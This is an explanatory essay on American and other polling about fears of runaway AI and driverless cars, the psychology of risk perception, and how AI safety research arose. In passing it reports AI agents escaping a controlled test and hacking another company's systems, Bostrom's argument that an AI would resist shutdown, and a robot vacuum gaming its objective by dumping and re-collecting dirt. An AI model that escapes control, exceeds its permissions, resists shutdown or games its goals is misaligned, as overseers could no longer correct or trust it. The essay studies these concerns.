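# Public fear of runaway AI and driverless cars, and its influence on AI safety research

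## What do people fear about AI and driverless cars?

Two public fears have accompanied the development of artificial intelligence (AI). One is the fear of runaway AI, a system that acts against human wishes and that nobody can stop. Researchers call this danger loss of control. The other is that a driverless car will injure someone. A driverless car does all the driving without a human ready to take over. A car that steers and brakes by itself but needs a driver to supervise it is only driver-assisted.

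Both fears are about machines making decisions that people used to make, and researchers have spent years trying to prevent both kinds of harm. Public fear may have prompted this research, or at least steered it. It matters whether it did, because if researchers choose problems based on public fear, and what frightens people isn't what goes wrong, money and talent go to the wrong problems. But researchers who ignore the fear may find that the public rejects even a system that works well.

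AI safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing harm, whether through accidents, misuse or loss of control. Alignment is the part of it that tries to get an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. A research agenda is the set of problems that a field's funders, laboratories and researchers choose to work on. A failure mode is a recurring way in which a system goes wrong, described by its cause rather than the resulting harm. If a car hits a cyclist because its software lost track of the cyclist behind a parked van, the failure mode is the software losing track, which an engineer can do something about.

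The distinction between harms and failure modes affects how to read opinion surveys. Pollsters mostly ask about harms, such as lost jobs or the end of humanity, and several failure modes can lead to the same harm. People may therefore fear the right outcome but have no view, or a mistaken one, about what would cause it.

### Runaway AI

American pollsters asked about AI repeatedly in September and October 2026. That summer, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had disclosed that some of its AI agents (programs that carry out computer tasks on their own) had escaped a controlled test and hacked another company's systems.

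Most Americans think AI is developing too quickly. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, summarised a September survey by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports that 64% of adults chose "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About 8 in 10 said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting the country's workers. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said "too fast", but most people in both parties wanted human control and protection for workers.

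The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports on a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, conducted online over four days ending on 20 September. In the poll, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. More than half (55%) thought slowing down AI development would be a good thing, 13% thought it would be a bad thing, and about a third were unsure or gave no answer. Asked to choose between developing AI safely and responsibly and staying ahead of the rest of the world, 73% chose safety and 23% chose staying ahead.

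Quinnipiac University's pollsters asked adults directly how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival, which neither of the other two polls did. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, reports that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, which gives the headline figure of 73%. Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity* reports that 1,202 adults were interviewed from 24 to 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points.

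The same respondents then had to choose which concerned them more: 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity. A CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, taken from 16 to 18 September, found the same order. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that even more worry about people using the models to harm others. Quinnipiac made respondents choose between the two worries, while CBS reported on both. Since the order was the same, it deserves more trust than any single percentage here.

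### Driverless cars

Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota whom AP interviewed alongside its poll, worried first about what AI would do to his job. He feared that self-driving trucks might work well enough to replace him, and pictured them running up and down the interstate day and night, loading and unloading without him. Later in the interview he brought up "Terminator", the film in which robots turn on humanity.

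Surveys about driverless cars seldom measure that worry, because the usual question is whether the respondent would ride in one. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 American adults between 17 and 23 February how comfortable they would be as passengers. Of these, 71% said they would be uncomfortable, including 43% who would be "not at all comfortable". Another 16% would be somewhat comfortable, and 7% extremely or very comfortable. Only 5% of respondents had ever ridden in a driverless car.

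Among the few people who had taken a ride, 40% said they would be extremely or very comfortable in a driverless car, against 5% of people who had not. Riding may reduce the fear, but people who were already at ease with the idea were presumably more likely to book a ride. Pew interviewed riders only once, afterwards, so the survey cannot separate the effect of the ride from their earlier attitudes. The group of riders is also small, at 5% of the sample, or roughly 250 people.

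People outside the United States are uneasy too. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, which also covers buses, trains and metros, found that Britons were the most wary of the eight, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars.

Neither pollster establishes that people are afraid of injury. Discomfort can come from the strangeness of an empty driver's seat, distrust of the company or a dislike of giving up control of the car. AAA, the American motoring association, asks directly about fear in its yearly survey. All of these questions are about riding in a driverless car. Passengers can decline the ride, but pedestrians and cyclists have no say in whether a driverless car comes down the street. Someone who would never ride in one might not mind meeting one at a crossing, or the reverse.

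### How wording changes the order of worries

A pollster can accurately report that three-quarters of Americans fear runaway AI threatens human survival, or that a third do. Much of the difference comes from how strong a statement respondents must accept to count as worried.

Three more polls show this. Public First polled 2,064 adults for the news outlet Politico from 13 to 15 September, offering graded answers. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults, conducted from 9 to 13 October, asked which consequences of AI's growth were a "high risk"; The Pulse of NH carries ABC's report under the title *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. *25% of voters think AI could end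 humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran from 29 May to 3 June.

| What the respondent had to say | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% | The Blaze |
| Very concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 38% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
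| A significant risk or near certainty that AI destroys humanity | 37% | The Blaze |
| A high risk of human extinction | 33% | The Pulse of NH |
| Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% | Jain |
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | The Blaze |

In the three autumn polls, between 33% and 38% of respondents gave answers that expressed strong worry. "About a third of American adults" is therefore a safer summary than the headlines, which tend to combine the mildest worry with the strongest. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), apparently reporting on the Politico poll, said that about two-thirds of respondents "warn of moderate risk". Only 26% chose that answer, and the rest of the two-thirds chose a greater risk.

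Runaway AI also ranks lower among people's worries when pollsters describe it by its most extreme result, extinction. In the ABC poll, 33% rated extinction a high risk, the lowest share for any item, behind hacking of secure computer systems (73%), the elimination of many jobs (65%), people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI (62%) and growing economic inequality (54%). A Reuters/Ipsos poll of August 2025 asked about loss of control without mentioning extinction, and that worry came close to the top. According to Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025), 67% said AI would have "unpredictable consequences that people will ultimately not be able to control", and 71% were concerned about too many people being permanently out of work. Futurism's *The Average Person Is Far More Scared of AI Than Excited* reports that, in the same sample of more than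 4,400 adults, 77% were concerned about political chaos caused by America's rivals and 61% about AI's demand for electricity.

Respondents who rated hacking a high risk may have been thinking of a criminal using an AI tool, or of an AI agent that breaks into a computer without being told to, as OpenAI's did in the summer. An engineer would treat these as different problems with different remedies. The poll question does not distinguish between them, so hacking, the leading worry in the poll, could reflect a fear of misuse or of runaway AI.

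Some published poll results don't cover loss of control. Fox News surveyed 1,001 registered voters from 17 to 20 April 2026 on whether AI helps or hurts various parts of life. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reports that privacy ranked first (63% said AI hurts it) and job creation second (56%). The published list doesn't include AI escaping human control, so the ranking can't be used to compare that fear with the others.

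Job loss ranks high on nearly every list of fears about AI, though here too the share of people who worry depends on how the question is worded. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the March edition of the university's AI survey, found that seven in ten Americans thought AI would cut jobs. Fewer worried about their own household. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out of work* (2026) reported in June that 53% did, while 37% were not worried at all.

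Poll results on AI's harms depend as much on the answer options as on the question. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 34% said more good than harm. Gallup (2026), which asked about AI's effects more generally, included the option that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. 52% chose it, and 39% said more harm. On the pace of AI, by contrast, the main result hardly depends on the options. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) included "not sure", which 16% chose, and still found 63% saying "too quickly" in February, one point below AP-NORC's figure in September. In one of the polls in YouGov (2026), conducted from 9 to 11 May, 71% said "too fast". The people who choose "not sure" seem to be mainly those who would otherwise have said the pace was about right or too slow.

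AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86% of 1,007 likely voters, surveyed on 10 and 11 June, want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. The institute favours caution about AI, and its question mentioned no drawbacks, so an off switch was easy to support. In a Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". That is better evidence of a settled preference, because the respondents had heard at least one drawback.

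Even sincere fear may carry little weight in politics. Among the voters Jain describes, 27% thought AI likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high. Perhaps they did not quite mean it, or thought voting could do nothing about it. Either way, a legislator would get a very different idea of how frightened the public is from counting letters than a pollster would from survey percentages.

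### How fear could reach a research agenda

Public fear could change what researchers work on through money, law, the reaction to incidents, or researchers' own anticipation of rejection. Researchers and companies can also create the fear themselves. Showing that any of these happened takes evidence of which came first, whether the research deals with what people feared, and what would have happened otherwise. Evidence of what would have happened otherwise is the hardest to get, and most accounts leave it out.

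Funding is the most direct way for public fear to influence AI safety research. Donors are members of the public, and governments that give grants answer to voters. If frightened people pay for work on runaway AI, researchers will move towards it. In that case, fear should rise before the grants do, and the calls for proposals should name the feared outcome. There should also be some sign that the funder would have spent the money elsewhere if people had been less afraid. A donor who chose the subject long before most people had heard of it would be evidence against this explanation, however large the grants became later.

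Legislators can also turn fear into legal duties, such as tests before a release or reports after a crash, and companies then hire researchers to meet them. If this happens, the research should follow the text of the statute rather closely and grow once the duty takes effect. If companies not covered by the law take up the same work at the same time, the law probably did not cause it.

The influence of fear is harder to determine after an incident. A crash gives engineers a reason to study what went wrong whether or not anyone is afraid, and the publicity arrives in the same week. The crash can therefore frighten the public and redirect research without either effect causing the other. The same problem applies to the escape of OpenAI's agents. Researchers could isolate the effect of fear by comparing failures of similar severity that received very different amounts of attention. If the famous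 failure attracts far more research than the obscure one, publicity probably explains part of the difference.

Researchers can also act before anyone has objected. A carmaker that expects customers to refuse its driverless cars may pay for studies of how to make passengers feel safe. Much of this is acceptance research, which tries to explain or reduce public reluctance to use a technology. Such research may come before any measurable fear, so its timing is a misleading guide to whether fear prompted it. What the researchers wrote at the time about their motives is better evidence, though the opening paragraph of a paper is a poor place to look for it, because mentioning public concern is an easy way to make a topic sound important.

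Warnings from people in the AI industry could easily have influenced public fear in September 2026. Current and former employees of the AI company Anthropic were warning that AI could kill everyone, and the company's chief executive had called for a slowdown. The Blaze points out that Politico conducted its poll during this period. Quinnipiac's release opens by mentioning recent warnings about rogue AI agents, and 69% of respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

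Yet answers to the questions that pollsters had asked before the warnings barely changed afterward. The share of Americans who see AI's effect on society as negative went from 36% in August to 39% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll of September, a rise that sampling error could explain. Quinnipiac describes its result on harm and good as little changed since March. The complaint about speed was as common in February as in September. These results are evidence against the idea that one month of alarming statements created the public's mood. They are weaker evidence against the broader idea that researchers' warnings shape public fear, because researchers had been warning of loss of control for years before February, and because the repeated questions concern AI as a whole. The figures on extinction from June and October come from different questions, so they cannot show a trend.

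It would help to compare, within a single poll, how afraid the 69% who had followed the news were with how afraid the rest were. If the followers were no more afraid, the warnings probably had little effect. If they were more afraid, the result would be as ambiguous as Pew's finding about passengers, since worried people may read more news about AI. Pollsters could avoid this problem by showing the warnings to a random half of their sample and then asking everyone the same question.

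## Why do these technologies frighten people?

In the late 1960s, engineers wanted to know why the public accepted some dangers and refused others that killed fewer people. Chauncey Starr (1969), in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, looked for the answer in what people already did. He estimated each activity's deaths per hour of exposure and compared them with its benefit in dollars. He concluded that people accept roughly a thousand times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those others impose on them, such as electricity generation. However, the effect of choice can't be isolated from his figures, because skiing is also more familiar than a power station and kills people one at a time.

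In these surveys, people were more worried about riding in driverless cars than about walking near them. Starr's reasoning predicts the opposite, because only passengers have a choice. *Perceptions of Autonomous Vehicles* (Hulse, Xie and Galea, 2018) reports a survey of almost 1,000 people, who judged a driverless car riskier than an ordinary one for its passengers but less risky for pedestrians. *American Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Slips* (AAA – The Auto Club Group, 2018) found more concern about pedestrians' safety, with 63% of American adults saying they would feel less safe walking or cycling near a self-driving vehicle, but 73% of drivers said they would be too afraid to ride in one.

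Fear of driverless cars may depend more on control than on choice. A passenger gives up control of the car, which a pedestrian never had. In AAA's *Consumer Sentiment on Automated Vehicles* (2020), 72% of Americans said they would feel safer in a self-driving car if they could take over when something went wrong. Only 47% said they would feel safer if the car had passed rigorous testing and inspections.

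### Dread and the unknown

Psychologists later asked people about their reasons directly. *Perception of Risk* (Slovic, 1987) describes the approach, known as the psychometric method. Researchers list hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power, and participants rate each one on many scales, including how new it is, whether the people exposed to it know the danger, whether they can control it, and whether it kills one person at a time or many at once. The researchers then average the ratings to give each hazard a profile of scores.

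Many of the scales overlap. Hazards that people call uncontrollable, for example, they also tend to call catastrophic. Factor analysis is a statistical technique that looks for a few underlying dimensions that could produce such overlaps. With two dimensions, the model for each hazard's average score on a given scale is

score ≈ (a × dread) + (b × unknown) + remainder

where "dread" and "unknown" belong to the hazard, and the weights a and b belong to the scale. In a study of 81 hazards and 18 scales, the dread dimension combined lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and an unfair spread of risks and benefits. The unknown dimension combined newness, delayed harm and dangers that people cannot observe or that science does not understand.

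On a map of these two axes, the further a hazard lies towards dread, the riskier people consider it and the more strictly they want governments to regulate it. Experts' ratings follow yearly deaths much more closely. In an earlier comparison of 30 activities and technologies, members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while experts put it twentieth. The League's members ranked it first even though they expected it to kill fewer people in an average year than anything else on the list.

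Averaging people's ratings makes the pattern look tidier than it is. Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist, objected that the dimensions explain differences between hazards' average ratings well, but only a modest part of why one person is more frightened than another.

Slovic's 81 hazards included neither runaway AI nor driverless cars, so their places on the map are mostly inferred. Runaway AI probably belongs near nuclear reactor accidents, in the corner where both dread and the unknown are high. By definition nobody can stop it, and in its extreme form it kills everyone. Two-thirds of Americans told Ipsos that AI would have unpredictable and uncontrollable consequences, which is close to both dimensions. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) also describes AI as typically new and hard to control, but that description comes from earlier research and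 applies to AI in general, which includes spam filters as well as systems that escape their developers' control.

Driverless cars are harder to place. They score high on the unknown because they are new and passengers can't inspect the software. But a crash usually harms a few people, as an ordinary car crash does, which suggests they fall near the middle on dread. Participants in the survey by Hulse and colleagues rated them "somewhat low risk" overall. People's comfort also seems to depend on what the vehicle carries. AAA's *Three in Four Americans Remain Afraid of Fully Self-Driving Vehicles* (2019) reports that 53% were comfortable with slow people movers like those at airports and 44% with driverless delivery of food or packages. The figure was 19% for carrying children or other family members, according to Insurance Journal (2019).

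### How safe a driverless car has to be

Some experiments have measured people's extra caution about self-driving vehicles. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) divided 499 people into groups that considered either self-driving vehicles or vehicles with human drivers. Each person judged whether a stated frequency of traffic deaths or injuries was acceptable. The researchers then fitted a curve for each kind of vehicle, relating the share of people who accepted a risk to the logarithm of that risk. With these curves, they could compare the risk levels that the same share of people would accept for each kind of vehicle.

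Self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones for respondents to tolerate them. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about one-hundredth of the current traffic risk. The gap in required safety appeared even though different people judged each kind of vehicle, so nobody had to justify a double standard.

*How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) identified two psychological causes of such demands in three preregistered studies with 4,566 participants. One is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a machine even when it performs as well as a person. The other is that most people think they drive better than average. Manufacturers compare their cars with the average driver, but customers compare them with themselves. A driver who believes her crash risk is a quarter of the average would see no safety gain in a car four times as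 safe as the average driver. Both tendencies proved hard to change.

In AAA's *More Americans Willing to Ride in Fully Self-Driving Cars* (2018), 73% of drivers rated themselves better than average, including eight in ten men. Some of them may be right, since a minority of reckless drivers could cause enough crashes to raise the average crash rate above that of most other drivers. But men were more confident than women and also less afraid, with 52% saying they would fear riding in a self-driving car, compared with 73% of women. Confidence in one's own driving therefore can't be the main reason for women's greater fear.

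Drivers in these studies judged risks on paper, but people booking a ride rarely see a crash rate and may accept less safety than they say they want. The preference for a wide safety margin has still lasted. In a 2026 survey by the market research company Cox Automotive, 64% of people who had never used a robotaxi (a driverless taxi) wanted it to be "significantly safer" than a human driver, according to Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds*.

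### Do accidents cause the fear?

Slovic argued that a small accident can cause great alarm if people take it as a sign that a new technology is poorly understood. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson and colleagues, 1988) described how the alarm could spread. Journalists, government agencies, campaigners and friends pass on information about an event. Each selects some details, interprets them, attaches values to them and decides how to respond. The responses have effects such as lost sales, lawsuits or new rules. Other groups react to these effects, and the alarm may reach companies or technologies that had no part in the original event. The same process can also make a hazard seem smaller than it is.

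Since the framework allows for both large and small reactions, no single reaction can refute it. AAA's yearly survey has run long enough to test a narrower claim, that fear rises after a widely reported crash.

*Majority of Americans Fear Riding in Self-Driving Cars, Poll Finds* (Gajanan, 2017) reported that 78% of respondents were afraid to ride in a self-driving car in early 2017, the same share as the year before. Between the two surveys, a driver using Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, had died in Florida. By late 2017 the share had fallen to 63%. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) reported that 73% were afraid a few weeks later. Among millennials, the share rose from 49% to 64%. In January 2019, 71% of all respondents were still afraid.

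The ten-point rise in fear in spring 2018 is good evidence that accidents can frighten people. It came within about four months, AAA interviewed by telephone both times, and the change is too large to attribute to sampling error. Government Technology's *Self Driving Cars Still Scare a Majority of Americans* reports a four-point margin of error for April's sample of 1,014. But more drivers had been afraid in early 2017, before any self-driving test vehicle had killed a pedestrian, so most of the fear didn't depend on the first such death.

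The absence of crashes does not easily explain the fifteen-point fall during 2017 either, but a change of wording might explain part of it. The AAA (2017) fact sheet refers to a "self-driving vehicle", and the next year's release to a "fully self-driving vehicle". If interviewers changed the question in the same way, the two groups of respondents may have pictured different cars.

A larger break came in 2020, when AAA moved most of its interviews online and warned that the results were not directly comparable with earlier ones. Teslarati reports that 54% of respondents were afraid in 2021, 55% in 2022, 68% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. InsideEVs reports that the share fell to 61% in 2025. The other answers suggest that something other than a great calming of public opinion explains why the 2021 and 2022 figures are so far below the 71% of 2019. Carey's *AAA* and Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles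 Persists* give some of these answers for the later years.

| AAA survey | Main method | Afraid | Unsure | Would trust the car | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Telephone | 78% | 4% | 19% | AAA; Gajanan |
| April 2018 | Telephone | 73% | 7% | 20% | AAA – The Auto Club Group |
| January 2020 | Online | about 60% (by subtraction) | 28% | 12% | AAA |
| January 2024 | Online | 66% | 25% | 9% | Carey; Puma |
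| January 2025 | Online | 61% | 26% | 13% | InsideEVs |

Between April 2018 and January 2020, fear and trust both fell, and the share of unsure respondents quadrupled. The apparent drop in fear may be largely due to the switch from interviews to an on-screen survey, because people probably choose "unsure" more readily when they see it on a screen than when they must volunteer it to an interviewer.

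The jump from 55% to 68% took place within the online series, so the change of method can't explain it. Nor can the crash in San Francisco in which a driverless Cruise taxi injured a pedestrian, because it happened nine months after the survey, which Valdosta Today dates to 13 to 17 January 2023. The following January, after the crash, the share who were afraid was two points lower. The drop to 61% in 2025 is also too small to separate from sampling error.

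FOX 5 DC's *AAA* reports that Greg Brannon, AAA's director of automotive research, blamed the 2023 jump in fear on crashes "from over-reliance on current vehicle technologies". He meant crashes of driver-assisted cars, which could make people afraid of driverless ones if they confuse the two. Many people do. In the 2024 survey, four in ten drivers either believed they could buy a car that drives itself while they sleep or weren't sure.

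Evidence from AAA's own research foundation counts against Brannon's explanation. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) uses a separate yearly survey that asked the same questions each year. Drivers' trust that driver-assisted cars would reduce crashes rose, while their trust in driverless cars fell. If crashes of driver-assisted cars had caused the alarm, trust in those cars should have fallen too. This evidence isn't decisive, because the Foundation showed respondents a video explaining the levels of automation and excluded those who still understood little. The remaining respondents were less likely than other drivers to confuse the two kinds of car.

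The Foundation also found that comfort with driverless trains and subways rose while comfort with robotaxis fell, so the lack of a human driver can't be people's only objection. Malfunction was the leading worry. In 2025, 80.6% of drivers were very or extremely concerned about it in a car that could drive itself anywhere, compared with 47.2% for a driver-assisted car. The Foundation suggests that news of robotaxis passing stopped school buses and driving through police scenes may have shaped these views, but it did not compare people who had seen such reports with people who had not.

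### Films, news and warnings

No accident of the kind people imagine can explain the fear of runaway AI in its extreme form, because humanity is still here. Stories are an obvious alternative. Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, examined 300 fictional and non-fictional works and sorted their themes into four pairs:

- AI may bring immortality, but people may lose their humanity.
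- AI may free people from work, but leave them obsolete.
- AI may gratify their desires, but alienate them from one another.
- AI may give them power over others, but rise up against them.

In each pair, the hope turns into the fear when people lose control. This shows that the uprising in "Terminator" belongs to a long tradition. Films may have created the fear, or writers may use the theme because audiences already find it frightening. To find out whether films make people more afraid, researchers would need to measure people's views before and after a film, or compare viewers with similar people who had not seen it.

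Newspapers are an even less likely source of general gloom about AI. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) studied thirty years of New York Times coverage, up to 2016. They extracted paragraphs that mentioned AI and paid people online to label the tone and the specific hopes and worries. Coverage increased sharply after 2009 and was more optimistic than pessimistic throughout the period, but concern about loss of control became more common in the later years. Readers could have picked up that fear without becoming gloomy about AI as a whole. The study can't settle the matter, because it covered only one newspaper and did not measure what its readers believed.

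The effect of direct warnings is easier to see. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people at Harvard before and after an event about AI risk. Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk there arguing that advanced AI could cause extinction, and a moderated conversation with counterarguments followed. The 89 people who completed both surveys estimated the chance of extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment if AI development went largely unimpeded. Their median estimate rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it.

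The median makes the change look larger than it was. Respondents picked from broad ranges, and 61% picked the same one both times. The average estimate rose by about six points. Estimates changed most among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the argument; nine raised theirs and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. But the audience had chosen to attend, nobody answered the same questions without hearing the talk, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. The event is evidence that a warning can raise interested newcomers' estimates, at least briefly.

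### Experience and temperament

Cox Automotive's survey suggests that riding in a driverless car reduces fear. Among people who had used a robotaxi, 83% said their perception of autonomous vehicles improved afterwards. This is more informative than Pew's comparison of riders with everyone else, because Cox asked riders how their own views had changed. But the result relies on riders remembering what they used to think, and it excludes people who would refuse a ride. Among those who had never ridden, 61% were uncomfortable without a human driver.

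Riders also differ from other people before their first ride. *America Meets the Self-Driving Car*, a survey of 8,567 people by the TBD National Center at the University of Texas, found that 10.2% of men had ridden in an autonomous vehicle, compared with 4.1% of women. Riding was most common among people aged 25 to 44, people with a master's degree or higher, and residents of the western states. AAA's surveys found that men and younger drivers were already less afraid when hardly anyone had ridden in one.

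Cox's sample may be unusual as well. Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* reports that 18% of Cox's respondents had used a robotaxi, while Pew Research Center had found 5% in February. Robotaxi services are growing, but probably not fast enough to more than triple the number of riders in eight months. To measure how much of the improvement comes from the ride, researchers could give free rides to a random selection of reluctant people and compare them with others still waiting for theirs.

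Some people may worry more than others, whatever the hazard. Rafe and colleagues used latent class analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of people with similar patterns of answers, to study responses to nine questions about AI's risks in a Pew survey of 5,255 American adults. They found four groups, the most worried of which, labelled "Extreme Alarm", made up 29.1% of adults. The more concerned a group was about AI, the more serious it considered local driving hazards such as speeding, drunk driving and drivers using their phones.

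Those are dangers from human drivers, so fear of machines escaping control can't explain the link. A general tendency to see the world as dangerous could explain it, and so could a habit of choosing the strongest answer on questionnaires. When respondents compared AI's driving with a human's, their answers depended on how much they trusted AI rather than how much it worried them. Someone can therefore be alarmed about AI in general and still think it drives better than people do.

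## Did fear of runaway AI create AI safety research?

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever more intelligent machines until people can no longer keep up. Stories about machine revolts were already decades old, and films soon brought them to a much larger audience. For a long time, few computer scientists saw runaway machines as a research problem. A scientific panel, a grant programme and a list of experiments on the subject followed between 2008 and 2016. The order of events helps show whether public fear caused these developments.

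One early argument for making AI safe appealed to public opinion. In 1994, the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni argued that society would reject autonomous agents without "some credible means of making them safe". *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) quotes them. Hardly anyone outside a laboratory had met such an agent in 1994, so Weld and Etzioni were predicting public fear rather than responding to it.

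### A panel on public anxieties

The clearest case of researchers responding to public alarm came in 2008. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, commissioned a panel of leading AI researchers to consider the long-term effects of their work. AAAI asked the panel to separate myths from realistic possibilities. Its description of the task mentioned Good's intelligence explosion, films about machines escaping control and "anxieties about AI in the public and scientific realms".

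The panellists met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the dangers of genetic engineering. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) summarised their findings. One group dealt with lay people's concerns about losing control of AI, another with shorter-term problems such as privacy and criminal use of AI, and a third with law and ethics. The panellists were sceptical about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control, but they still wanted more research on verifying how complex systems can behave, to reduce unexpected outcomes. The group on loss of control also suggested telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were.

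Public fear was therefore part of the reason for the meeting, but the panellists mainly responded to it with reassurance. They also gave little evidence of the fear. Some panellists thought that non-experts felt a growing urgency, but the report cited no survey, and its example was a book and forthcoming film called "The Singularity is Near". The panel may have been answering a few futurists and film-makers rather than the general public.

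The Asilomar meeting, called partly to examine public anxiety about AI, became front-page news. The sharp rise in New York Times coverage of AI, mentioned earlier, began in late 2009. Fast and Horvitz could not establish its cause, but they noted that it followed both the front-page story and advances in neural networks. One of their examples of the fear of losing control is a 2009 article about computer scientists debating limits on their own research, which is almost certainly about the meeting.

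By 2016 the share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control was more than triple its level in the 1980s. That trend rests on only 231 mentions in thirty years, and a paragraph counted if just one of three paid readers saw the concern in it. Horvitz was also studying the reception of a panel he had chaired. But the order of events in 2009 doesn't depend on the trend, and is evidence that researchers can feed public fear even when trying to calm it.

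### A book, a letter and a donor

Researchers' opinions changed over the next five years. Bart Selman, who chaired the panel with Horvitz, described the change in a set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*. He recalled that in 2009 the warnings came from outside AI and researchers found them alarmist. Five years later, a good fraction of researchers took the prospect of human-level AI more seriously, mainly because machines had begun to see and hear. The other reasons he gave were also technical or commercial, including larger engineering teams and more computing power, and he did not list public pressure. This is one participant's recollection, but he had no obvious reason to leave the public out, since its anxieties had been part of the panel's brief.

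In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine with almost any goal would have reasons to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources, because both would help it reach the goal. If the machine were far more capable than people, they might be unable to correct a mistake in the goal they had given it. The book was a bestseller, so it is part of the history of public fear as well as of research. But it influenced funding through a few readers. Oxford's announcement, *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research*, links the growth of Bostrom's institute to the book and mentions endorsements from Musk and Bill Gates.

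The Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run charity concerned with dangers to humanity, held a private conference in Puerto Rico from 2 to 4 January 2015. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of both Skype and the institute, paid for it, according to *The future of artificial intelligence*, a post from CRASSH, a Cambridge research centre. An open letter followed, and more than 70 researchers had signed it by 11 January, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). On 15 January, Elon Musk gave $10 million for research grants.

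The letter would not have frightened many people. Its signatories agreed that AI systems "must do what we want them to do", and the text that the Future of Life Institute published mentioned neither extinction nor loss of control. The signatories included Horvitz, Selman and Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, as well as the founders of the AI company DeepMind. More than 8,000 people eventually signed, but Musk made his donation within two weeks of the conference, so he can't have been responding to a mass petition.

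The institute says that agreement among leading researchers persuaded Musk to make the gift. This is only partly convincing, because Musk was already worried about AI. He had been warning about it in public during 2014, he attended the conference, and CSER (2015) described him as one of its advisers. The letter may still have determined when he gave and to whom.

A longer document accompanied the letter, and Russell and his co-authors later published it as an article. They divided the technical work into four areas:

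- Verification asks whether engineers built the system according to its specification.
- Validity asks whether a system that meets the specification still does something unwanted.
- Security is protection against outsiders who try to manipulate the system.
- Control is the ability of people to correct the system once it is running.

The difference between verification and validity explains why a proof of correctness isn't enough. Such a proof has the form

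if the environment satisfies φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies ψ

where φ stands for the designer's assumptions and ψ for the requirements. The proof can be sound while the system fails, because φ is false in the real world or because ψ is the wrong requirement. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to collect as much dirt as possible. It can satisfy ψ perfectly by emptying its container on the floor and collecting the same dirt again.

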